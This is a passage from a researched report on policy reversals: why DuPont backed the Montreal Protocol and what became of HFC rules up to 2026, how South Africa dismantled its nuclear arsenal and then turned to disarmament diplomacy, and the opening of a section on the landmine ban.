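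DuPont said that it had followed the science. The best evidence for this is its decision in March 1988 to stop making CFCs entirely. It announced the decision within a week of a report by an expert panel convened by NASA, which found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may be true, but DuPont had been preparing to move to substitutes since 1986, when the science was less settled. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, gives American firms some credit for following the science in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. Sunstein, drawing on the book, describes them as showing some sensitivity to the evidence while European producers tried to hold on to their markets.

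DuPont also had reason to fear regulation that applied only to American companies. The EPA said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. American producers remembered 1978, when they had lost customers at home and Europeans had gained market share. If limits were coming, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also bound ICI. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont backed the Montreal terms as a milder alternative to domestic rules, and that its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

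The third explanation is profit. The two most common CFCs had earned poor profits since the late 1970s. DuPont expected their replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were so difficult to make that only a few large companies could compete. Since the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, buyers would probably accept the higher price. European governments suspected that American companies had already secretly developed substitutes. Sunstein, citing Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also links the industry's shift to progress on safe substitutes.

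DuPont had cut its research on substitutes a few years earlier, which makes the suspected secret breakthrough seem unlikely. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress by 1986 as limited. The change was that governments might now create a market for substitutes. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, wrote that substitutes could never have competed with CFCs because they cost more, so DuPont could profit from them only if the law restricted the cheaper product. Some observers have suggested that DuPont changed its position because its CFC patents were expiring, but DuPont officials denied it.

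Fear of domestic regulation therefore best explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986 and why it wanted a treaty. The profits it expected from substitutes explain why it did not fight harder to keep CFCs. They also affected how it talked about the science. Once it had committed to substitutes, it stopped emphasising the uncertainties, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

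The new business earned less than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs. It also limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the substitutes that DuPont had expected to meet much of the demand, because they too damage ozone, though less. DuPont could not have foreseen these setbacks in 1986, so they do not count against the profit explanation.

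### The split in the Reagan administration

The EPA wanted large cuts, but the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the president, was sceptical. Other officials sided with the industry, accepting a freeze but no reductions. The Senate supported the EPA in 1987, voting 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50 percent and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

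Benedick recalled that the "major break" came with a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The council found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the cost of controls, whether it used the industry's cost figures or the EPA's. This undercut the sceptics' main objection, which was the cost.

The EPA published its fullest estimates of the costs and benefits of limiting CFCs in August 1988, after the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol, so those estimates could not have decided the debate over the treaty. The *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared several policies with a future in which nobody limited CFCs. In that future, the ozone layer would shrink by half or more by the end of the twenty-first century, and 3.7 million more Americans born before 2075 would die of skin cancer. The agency valued each death avoided at $3 million and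 discounted future costs and benefits at 2 percent a year.

| Policy | Benefits to Americans | Costs to Americans | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs | $3,314bn | $7bn | $3,307bn |
| Montreal terms, widely adopted | $3,575bn | $21bn | $3,554bn |
| Montreal terms, United States alone | $1,373bn | $21bn | $1,352bn |

*Present values in 1985 dollars, counting costs to 2075 and benefits to people born before then.*

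Nearly all of the benefit came from avoided deaths, most of them far in the future, so the result depended heavily on the discount rate. At 6 percent, the value of the deaths avoided was still about 12 times the cost. The cost figures assumed that industries would adopt alternatives quickly, and slower adoption could have more than doubled them. Lieberman (2011), in *EPA's 32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, accuses the agency of exaggerating. He notes that when it later wanted to reduce ground-level ozone, which also blocks ultraviolet radiation, it called the health effects of losing that protection uncertain and probably very small. The inconsistency is real, but the estimated benefits of the Montreal terms were about 170 times the costs, so they would have exceeded the costs even if the estimate was a hundred times too high.

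The estimates also help explain why the United States campaigned for a treaty. Cutting its own CFCs was worthwhile even if no other country did the same, but wide participation added about 2.2 trillion dollars in benefits at no extra cost to Americans. Sunstein reports a projection that, if the United States acted alone, the world would still lose 49 percent of its ozone by 2100, almost as much as with no controls. Under the treaty, the loss would be 1.2 percent.

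The figures do less to explain why the United States demanded such deep cuts. A freeze would have brought more than 90 percent of the benefits for a third of the cost, although the deeper cuts were still worth the extra cost. Parson credits the deep cuts mainly to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad.

### The bargain at Montreal

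The United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent. Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also wanted strict limits, while the European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, offered a freeze. Delegates from more than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987 and settled on a compromise, which 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed on 16 September. The Montreal Protocol froze CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and required cuts of 20 percent by 1993 and 50 percent by 1998. It also froze the use of halons, related chemicals that put out fires, from about 1992. Reagan signed the American ratification in April 1988 after a unanimous Senate vote.

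The treaty would take effect only once eleven countries together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members would not bear the cost while most of the industry stayed outside.

Governments then tightened the limits as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes arrived. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. European governments were now pressing for a firm timetable, and ICI, too, had seen a commercial opportunity in substitutes. President George H. W. Bush later brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

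### Making it pay to join

Negotiators had to prevent CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. DuPont had warned of this, since companies there could have sold cheap CFCs to everyone else. The protocol therefore restricted trade between members and non-members, first in the chemicals themselves and later in products that contained them. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would lose most of its customers, or its suppliers if it relied on imports. Non-members lost more trade with each country that joined, which gave governments a material reason to join in addition to the wish for legitimacy that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

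Trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out, but poorer countries also wanted a reward for joining. India and China, which were only beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers, pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The health benefits may also have mattered less to them, because the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people. The 1987 text let developing countries increase their use up to a limit for ten years, then gave them ten more years to cut it by half.

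In London in 1990, richer members also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to switch to other chemicals. Sunstein puts its initial size at 400 million dollars. The United States has contributed about a quarter of the money since 1991 (Schonhardt, 2025, *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*). Developing countries had also asked for the technology, but the agreement did not require companies to license it, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of their inventions. The fund helped American exporters because countries that used it to replace old equipment often bought American products.

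These inducements worked partly because governments could tell who was keeping the agreement. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and their trade association already had a reliable system for reporting output. Scientists can also detect large-scale cheating by measuring CFCs in the air, whereas nobody has a comparable way to detect a secret stock of anthrax.

The Montreal Protocol was the first United Nations treaty that every country joined. IGSD, an environmental institute, reports that the treaty's members have phased out nearly all of about 100 ozone-depleting substances, and that the ozone layer should recover by 2066.

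### Limits on the replacements

As manufacturers phased out CFCs, many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone but trap far more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide. In 2016, the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to an amendment that reduces HFC use in stages.

American policy on HFCs has changed direction several times. In 2015 Barack Obama's EPA tried to restrict some of them under the law on ozone-depleting substances, but a federal appeals court rejected the attempt, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Donald Trump's first administration announced support for the Kigali Amendment in November 2017, according to NRDC's *Montreal Protocol Birthday Talks End on Upbeat Note*. In 2020 Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, under which the EPA set out to cut HFCs by 85 percent. The Senate approved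 the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

Industry's reasons resembled those of 1986. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that the amendment would open markets to American companies that were already changing over. Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a new generation of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours's chief executive met the head of the EPA in 2017 to promote them, and that the company also wanted help holding off more environmentally friendly rivals. A producer with a substitute to sell may support limits on the old chemical but oppose limits that would favour a better substitute. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity opposed ratification, calling the amendment in effect a tax on air conditioning and objecting that the treaty treats China as a developing country, which entitles it to subsidies.

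### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration has been less supportive. In 2025 it proposed cancelling American funding for the Montreal Protocol as part of a wider cut to international programmes. It also reopened a 2023 rule that set deadlines for ending the use of the most heat-trapping HFCs in new equipment.

The EPA announced the revised rule at the White House on 21 May 2026. It moved supermarkets' deadline for new refrigeration systems from January 2027 to January 2032, according to Refindustry's *EPA Delays Low-GWP Refrigerant Deadlines, Splitting the US Cooling Industry* (2026). EPA (2026) estimated that this rule and a related proposal on leak repairs would save more than 2.4 billion dollars and lower food prices. HARDI, which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, replied that the changes could add nearly 8 billion dollars in costs.

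Much of the opposition came from business. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash among American manufacturers. Companies that had already changed their products now had to compete with others that had not. In June, HARDI and other trade groups challenged the rule in federal court, calling the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In July, 18 states, Washington DC and New York City also sued (SEJ, 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia company, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

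The limits remain law despite the delay. The EPA acknowledged that it must carry out the AIM Act unless Congress changes it, and in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that sought to curb the agency's powers under the Act, according to Kurt (2026), *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*. The United States is also still a party to the Kigali Amendment.

Other countries are still reducing HFCs. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The parties met in Kigali that month and agreed to put 695 million dollars into the Multilateral Fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).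 That was less than the previous replenishment, which IISD reported as just under a billion. It was also below the 1.23 to 1.69 billion dollars that the protocol's experts had estimated developing countries would need for 2027 to 2029, according to an earlier allAfrica article.

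## South Africa and nuclear weapons

The United States limited its own use of CFCs and then campaigned for other countries to do the same. In South Africa, two opposing governments took these two steps. The National Party, which ran the apartheid system of white minority rule, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. The African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement it had been fighting, won the country's first democratic election in 1994 and then did most of the campaigning against nuclear weapons.

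### Why the apartheid government wanted the bomb

South Africa has large reserves of uranium, and in the 1970s its scientists built a pilot plant to enrich it by a method they had invented. The country could therefore make a bomb from uranium, whereas Sweden had depended on plutonium from reactors.

A 1974 coup in Portugal led to the end of Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique, which had separated South Africa from hostile states to the north. Cuban troops with Soviet support arrived in Angola, and South African forces joined the civil war there in 1975. The United States had asked South Africa to cooperate secretly with the CIA in Angola, but Congress ended American involvement in 1976. Using South African, American and British archives, Van Wyk and Möser (2019) find in *1989 in South(ern) Africa* that the government concluded it could not count on outside help. Magnus Malan, a former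 defence minister, later justified the bomb by saying that "the Russians had one and we had the Russians in Angola".

In August 1977 the Soviet Union spotted an underground test site that South Africa was building in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from both. That year the UN also imposed an arms embargo, and South Africa lost its seat on the IAEA's board. Its leaders saw this isolation as another reason to have a bomb. In 1978 the government formally decided to build a small arsenal. P.W. Botha, the new prime minister, chaired the cabinet committee in charge. F.W. de Klerk, then the minister of mining, and Pik Botha, the foreign minister (no relation to the prime minister), were also members, and both later helped to end the programme.

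Other accounts give an earlier date. De Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the government had decided on a deterrent "as early as 1974" (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' chronology, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, cites an American intelligence report that gives 1973. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) describes a 1974 decision to explode one device, supposedly for peaceful purposes, and a 1978 decision to build weapons. The Cuban troop build-up in Angola, which began in 1975, can explain why South Africa built an arsenal, but the country's work on nuclear explosives had already grown out of the civilian programme.

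### Six bombs and a plan to use them on Washington

Armscor, the state arms company, had finished six bombs by 1989 and was working on a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, the simplest design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Armscor stored the parts separately in steel vaults, and no single person had all the codes.

The programme was small. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *PPNN Workshop, Zimbabwe, April 2-4, 1993* (1993), a South African briefing for foreign experts, puts the total cost at 700 to 800 million rand, less than half a percent of the defence budget, and the workforce at about 400 at any one time. The ANC disputed the cost, saying the government had hidden millions more in secret budgets.

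For several years nobody had worked out in detail what the bombs were for. In 1983 André Buys, the manager of Armscor's bomb plant, set up a group to write a strategy because he feared that leaders might otherwise make an irrational decision in a crisis. The government approved the result in 1986 or 1987, according to Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, who draws on the political scientist Peter Liberman. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, dates the strategy to 1978, so the basic idea may be older than the detailed plan. It had three phases:

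1. While the military threat was low, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If Soviet-backed forces threatened to invade South Africa or Namibia, the neighbouring territory it controlled, it would secretly tell the United States and other Western governments about the bombs and expect them to defuse the crisis.
3. If they did nothing, it would announce the bombs or test one underground. If that also failed, it would explode one over the ocean 1,000 kilometres to the south and finally threaten to use them on the battlefield.

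Unlike most deterrents, which are aimed at enemies, South Africa's was mainly meant to frighten Western governments into helping it. The strategy depended on the West being more alarmed by a South African bomb than reluctant to rescue an apartheid state.

### How the government changed course

By the mid-1980s South Africa was in more trouble than when it started the programme. The United States and other countries imposed broad economic sanctions in 1986. ANC guerrillas kept up their attacks, and the government declared a series of states of emergency. Cuba sent more troops to Angola, and in 1987 the two sides fought to a stalemate at Cuito Cuanavale.

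In July 1988 South Africa asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for talks about joining the NPT. It still kept its options open that year by sending a small team back to the Kalahari to check whether the old test shafts were usable and to seal them. Meanwhile, negotiations to end the war continued, and on 22 December South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement in New York that gave Namibia its independence and provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave Angola.

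Three months before the agreement, the Department of Foreign Affairs had set out its case against the bomb in a secret memorandum. The document is unsigned. Van Wyk and Möser think that Pik Botha or the department's director-general probably wrote it, since they were the only people in the department who served on the committee in charge of nuclear decisions. The author considered three possible reasons for continuing and rejected each of them:

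- **Use.** There was hardly a suitable target in "the sparsely populated openness of Africa". Fallout would devastate the region, and the international response would destroy the government that had used the bomb.
- **Deterrence.** Years of deliberate uncertainty had not stopped ANC attacks, boycotts or sanctions, and had made South Africa more isolated. If it ever confirmed that it had the bomb, the superpowers might strike first.
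- **National pride.** South Africa would gain more pride from becoming a respected member of the international community than from admitting that it needed nuclear weapons to survive.

Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which supplied the uranium, were the programme's main supporters and still wanted to continue. Foreign Affairs had little influence under P.W. Botha, who relied on the armed forces and the intelligence services. That changed in 1989. P.W. Botha had a stroke in January, and the National Party narrowly chose de Klerk to replace him as its leader. Botha resigned as president in August. Pik Botha had meanwhile gained influence by negotiating the end of the war.

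Within two weeks of his election as president in September 1989, de Klerk appointed a committee of experts to review the programme. He told a small group of colleagues that South Africa should release Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, and join the NPT. In November he ordered Armscor, the AEC and the armed forces to end the programme. The order to dismantle the weapons is dated 26 February 1990 and is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'* (1990).

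De Klerk recalled that nobody argued forcefully against him. By then Armscor preferred to work on satellites and conventional missiles, and the AEC wanted to join the NPT. As in Sweden, the organisations that might have defended the bomb had other priorities. Secrecy also made the programme easier to end. Few South Africans knew about the weapons, so de Klerk had no public support for them to overcome.

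### Dismantling in secret

Workers took the bombs apart, melted the casings and returned the uranium to the AEC. They also destroyed the blueprints. South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents. De Klerk appointed a professor of nuclear physics, W.L. Mouton, to check that every gram of nuclear material was accounted for.

South Africa finished dismantling its nuclear weapons in early July 1991. Pik Botha signed the NPT on 8 July, and the country's membership took effect on 10 July. The government had put off joining partly because it feared that right-wing whites would call it a sell-out and partly because it hoped to get something in return for joining. It could not have joined earlier as a non-nuclear state without lying about its arsenal.

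Even then, Botha admitted only that South Africa had the potential to build a bomb. The expert committee had advised de Klerk to keep both the weapons and their destruction secret, and the NPT did not require new members to disclose past weapons work. But the ANC and the United States suspected that the government was hiding bomb parts and enriched uranium. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the six bombs and offered inspectors full access. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the next day, described the speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. At its briefing in Zimbabwe, South Africa gave the further reason that talks on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa could not continue while its nuclear status remained uncertain.

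Some doubts remained after the speech. The Independent reported a long-standing allegation that Israel had supplied nuclear experts in return for uranium and permission to test. De Klerk denied that South Africa had cooperated with any other country on the weapons.

Inspectors had to verify South Africa's nuclear disarmament after it had taken place. South Africa had kept its records of nuclear material, opened 15 years of production records and let inspectors visit any site they chose, including the Kalahari shafts. Inspectors could not account for the material exactly, partly because the pilot plant had left more than 600 cylinders of depleted uranium whose contents were very hard to measure precisely. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced. No international body verified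 the end of South Africa's chemical and biological programmes, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*.

### Why de Klerk gave up the bomb

De Klerk's main public explanation was that the threat had receded. He told parliament that after the settlement in Angola and the end of the Cold War the weapons were "not only superfluous" but an obstacle to better foreign relations. The dates partly support him, since the settlement came nine months before he took office. He also cited the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989, but by then he had already ordered the review and told colleagues that South Africa should join the NPT, so it cannot have started the change of policy. However, de Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the new situation left possible opponents without their arguments.

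The end of a threat explains why South Africa no longer needed the bombs, but not why it destroyed them. Babbage points out that they were cheap and secret, so it could have left a few in its vaults at little risk. The Foreign Affairs memorandum also fits this explanation poorly, because its author wanted to change course while Cuban troops were still in Angola. The bomb had been no help against sanctions or the ANC, the government's most pressing problems.

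South Africa wanted to end its isolation. Pik Botha urged de Klerk to improve relations with the world by freeing Mandela, giving up the bombs and joining the NPT. Giving up the bombs could not by itself have lifted the 1986 trade sanctions, which other countries had imposed because of apartheid. But foreign suppliers had also refused to provide nuclear fuel, and the IAEA had shut South Africa out of its General Conference. NPT membership could end that exclusion, and South Africa could join only if it had no nuclear weapons, which explains why it destroyed the arsenal instead of hiding it.

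De Klerk's government does not seem to have expected much profit from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 1989, officials at the Atomic Energy Corporation thought their enriched uranium would be too expensive for the world market even if joining lifted the restrictions on selling it. The main attraction was regaining international acceptance, which fits Sagan's norms model better than an explanation based on exports.

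**The United States applied pressure.** American officials had opposed the programme since at least 1977, and in July 1990 President George H. W. Bush wrote to de Klerk about joining the NPT. In his reply, *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (1990, Wilson Center Digital Archive), de Klerk confirmed his commitment to disarmament and raised the possibility of a nuclear-weapon-free zone. He had already ordered the bombs dismantled, so the exchange could only have affected how soon South Africa joined the treaty.

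There was no large reward for giving up the bomb either. AEC officials noted in November 1989 that South Africa was under pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would get nothing in return. Niel Barnard, the head of the National Intelligence Service, recalled that he and others had drawn up a "wish list" for Western governments, but nobody passed it on to the United States or Britain. Britain did advise that European countries would probably lift their ban on nuclear cooperation if South Africa joined, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions afterwards. These inducements made joining more attractive, but there is little sign that they led to the 1989 decision.

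**White leaders did not want to leave the bomb to an ANC government.** Babbage considers this the most convincing explanation. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies sign human rights treaties to bind later governments. In her view, de Klerk joined the NPT to "tie the hands" of the ANC.

The people involved disagree about whether fear of an ANC government with the bomb was a motive for dismantling the arsenal. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports that de Klerk denied it, but says his security officials probably felt differently. Waldo Stumpf, a senior AEC official who worked on the dismantling, also said that this was not the factor, and that he never had the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly. He thought that handing power to the black majority was complicated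 enough without the bombs, and that the world might not have accepted Mandela with "nukes in his backyard". Barnard called the prospect of an ANC bomb "an important reason for dismantling the nuclear arsenal". He worried that Mandela was close to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi.

These are all later recollections, and de Klerk had a reason to avoid citing a motive that would make his disarmament look like distrust of black rule. Better evidence comes from a record made at the time by a Foreign Affairs official, who had lunch with the AEC on 14 November 1989, the month de Klerk ended the programme. The AEC wanted South Africa to join the NPT as soon as possible because the ANC might come to power. So officials who dealt with the bomb did have this concern, though the record does not show that de Klerk shared it.

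Two facts count against the strongest version of Babbage's argument. The memorandum of September 1988 rejected the bomb before de Klerk began talks with the ANC, and for other reasons. De Klerk's government also kept the highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make, in a country that the ANC would soon govern, though Babbage could reply that the government put it under international inspection. The wish to be accepted abroad best explains why the government destroyed the weapons, and peace in Angola made it safe to do so. The expected change of government probably explains some of the hurry. Stumpf and Barnard differ less than they seem to, since both thought that bombs would have made the handover worse.

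### The ANC inherits the cause

In his 1993 speech, de Klerk said that South Africa would have more influence in talks on an African nuclear-weapon-free zone because it had acquired nuclear weapons and given them up. But the apartheid government was badly placed to lead a moral campaign, especially in Africa. The ANC had opposed the apartheid bomb for decades, mainly through its official Abdul Minty. After winning the April 1994 election, it gained the credit for giving up the weapons without the embarrassment of having built them.

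Its first opportunity came in 1995, when the NPT's members had to decide how long the treaty should last. They could extend it indefinitely, as the United States and its allies wanted, or for one or more fixed periods. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that South Africa joined in 1994, feared that an indefinite extension would make the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent and remove the pressure on the five nuclear powers to disarm.

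South Africa's foreign ministry had five officials working on non-proliferation, and none had attended an NPT review conference. Peter Goosen, who had worked on nuclear policy before the ANC came to power, led them. He favoured a "third option", which would extend the treaty for successive periods and require members to vote for each new one. His colleagues suggested periods of 15 years. The officials recommended the option to the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, but kept it secret from other countries so that South Africa could act as a broker. In public they spoke of extending the treaty "in perpetuity", which American and Canadian diplomats took to mean indefinitely.

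| Position | How it would work | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty becomes permanent | The United States, Russia, Canada and most Western states |
| 25-year periods | The treaty renews automatically or by a vote | Many non-aligned states |
| The "third option" | Members must vote for each new period | South Africa's diplomats |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends when the period does | Minty, according to a South African colleague |

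On 1 April 1995, just over two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki met Nzo, Minty and the diplomats in Pretoria. Goosen explained the options. Nzo and Minty favoured a limited extension, although Minty has since said he supported an indefinite one. Mbeki overruled them all. He said the treaty was too important to risk and that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was comparable to a human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions, but would also propose principles for judging whether the nuclear powers were meeting their commitments under the treaty. Goosen and his colleague Jean du Preez had to draft the principles overnight.

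Nzo announced the new position on 19 April. His eight principles included a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of bomb material and cuts in nuclear arsenals. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, based his negotiations on these principles. On 12 May members extended the NPT indefinitely and also adopted a set of principles and a stronger review process.

### Did the United States change Mbeki's mind?

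American officials lobbied South Africa hard. In February 1995 President Bill Clinton and Colin Powell, the recently retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Mandela, and Vice President Al Gore wrote to Mbeki. While Mbeki was in Washington from 26 February to 3 March, Clinton told him that permanent renewal was "my top foreign policy priority". A month later Mbeki imposed the American position on his own diplomats.

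Morojele (1995), in *A Crisis of Identity*, a paper for the South African Institute of International Affairs, reported that South Africa was praised for its skill in building consensus but also accused of bowing to American pressure. *A subtle call to greatness* argues more broadly that the end of the Cold War left the United States as the only superpower and allowed it to entrench a treaty that many countries considered unjust.

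Onderco and Van Wyk reply that American diplomats lobbied some seventy other countries too, and that the ANC had strong ties to the states on the other side. They think Mbeki weighed both relations with the United States and the new government's commitment to human rights, but admit that they can only speculate, because they could not interview him and no minutes of the meeting survive. Du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, goes further, saying that South African and American colleagues offered no evidence that pressure influenced the decision. He was in the room, but he also helped to write the policy and has reason to present it as South Africa's own.

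Even by Du Preez's account, the letters from Washington led to the meeting of 1 April. Until then senior politicians had paid little attention to the treaty, and without the meeting the diplomats would probably have gone to New York with their third option. American lobbying therefore prompted Mbeki to make a decision, even if it did not determine which one he made. Nobody has found an American source for the plan to attach principles, although Goosen had discussed similar ideas with a Canadian diplomat, Sven Jurchewsky.

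It is also uncertain how much South Africa's support mattered. Two weeks before the conference, German diplomats counted 101 countries firmly in favour of indefinite extension, more than enough to win a vote. Onderco and Van Wyk therefore think the treaty would have become permanent anyway, though after a bitter fight. Du Preez doubts these figures. Canada collected 103 signatures for indefinite extension, but some of the diplomats who signed had no instructions from home. Two campaign groups that studied the speeches found only 63 to 73 countries in favour. Onderco, Van Wyk and Du Preez agree that South Africa's principles allowed members to settle the question without a divisive vote.

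Minty, the ANC's veteran campaigner against the bomb, had called the treaty discriminatory less than a year before, but that June he defended the result in a South African newspaper article, *The South African concept on nukes* (1995). He then joined the foreign ministry and led its delegations to NPT meetings for most of the next two decades, as he recalled in an interview for the Wilson Center Digital Archive (2017). He became one of the people inside the government who supported nuclear restraint.

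### From the African zone to the ban treaty

In 1996 African states adopted a treaty that made the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They named the treaty after Pelindaba, the site of South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. According to The Loop's *Africa's disarmament experience holds lessons for a stalled nuclear debate*, the treaty also bans attacks on nuclear installations, which the NPT does not. South Africa ratified the treaty in 1998.

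That year South Africa also joined Sweden, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and Slovenia in the New Agenda Coalition, a group that pressed the nuclear powers to disarm. At the NPT conference of 2000 the coalition persuaded them to accept 13 practical steps and an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Du Preez writes that such promises now belong in history books. He does not think the third option would have worked better, because members would have had to renew the treaty at the 2022 conference, which ended without agreement.

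South Africa then backed a more radical measure, a treaty to ban nuclear weapons outright. It was among the leading supporters of UN negotiations on the ban in 2016, signed the resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 and ratified it in 2019. Sweden, which had left the New Agenda Coalition in 2013, did not join. South Africa had less to lose by joining, since it did not rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

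Jo-Ansie van Wyk's *South Africa's Nuclear Diplomacy Since the Termination of Its Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2014) argues that South Africa gained both material and non-material advantages from specialising in nuclear diplomacy, and that this helps to explain why it has not reversed its decision to give up nuclear weapons. Some Africans regretted the loss of the bomb. Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, lamented that South Africa had given up home-grown African skills.

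### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa destroyed its bombs but kept the highly enriched uranium inside them. De Klerk said in 1993 that the AEC would use it in the SAFARI-1 research reactor to make radioactive isotopes for medicine. The government told the Zimbabwe workshop that it would need all of its highly enriched uranium for this purpose and had no plans to transfer any abroad. Onderco and Van Wyk write that South Africa downgraded the uranium so that nobody could use it in weapons, but this does not fit the government's account or the more recent figures in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*, which lists a stock of between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

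The uranium stock gives South Africa some nuclear latency, but less than its size suggests. The uranium is under IAEA safeguards, and the country no longer has an enrichment plant to make more. It would also have to recreate the bomb designs it destroyed, although a gun-type bomb is not hard to design. Keeping the uranium is in tension with South Africa's campaigning against nuclear weapons, but it is consistent with another aim of the country's policy, which the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* describes as protecting non-nuclear states' access to peaceful nuclear energy.

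### South Africa's campaign in 2026

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. At the UN General Assembly in September, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, cited the dismantling of the country's arsenal, according to *At the UN* (2026) by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of groups that support the ban treaty.

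South Africa also presided over the ban treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December. The treaty had 75 members and 26 other signatories, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica. The conference president, the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said the idea that nuclear weapons could be kept forever and never used "defies credibility". The conference agreed on a joint declaration, Nippon.com reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for this help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

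## Landmines: Canada's campaign and the withdrawals of 2025

Anti-personnel mines are small explosives that go off when someone steps on them or touches a wire, and they can kill people decades after a war has ended. Canada used to make them, but in 1997 it destroyed its stock and hosted the signing of a treaty that bans them, commonly called the Ottawa Convention or the Mine Ban Treaty. By the middle of 2025 the treaty had 166 members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then became the first countries to leave it. Their departure is a good test of whether a reversal lasts when a threat returns.

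### The campaign for a ban

Armies lay anti-personnel mines to slow an attack, or to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the larger mines that destroy vehicles. The wars of the 1970s and 1980s left anti-personnel mines in fields and on footpaths in Cambodia, Angola, Afghanistan and many other countries, where they kept killing civilians. In 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee thought there were probably more than a hundred million in the ground, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A year later the American government estimated 60 to 70 million.

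Six organisations that worked in such places, among them Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. They wanted a ban with no exceptions. Governments were already discussing mines in UN talks on conventional weapons, but decisions there needed every state's agreement, and the states that used mines most would not accept a ban. In 1996 the talks produced only modest new limits.

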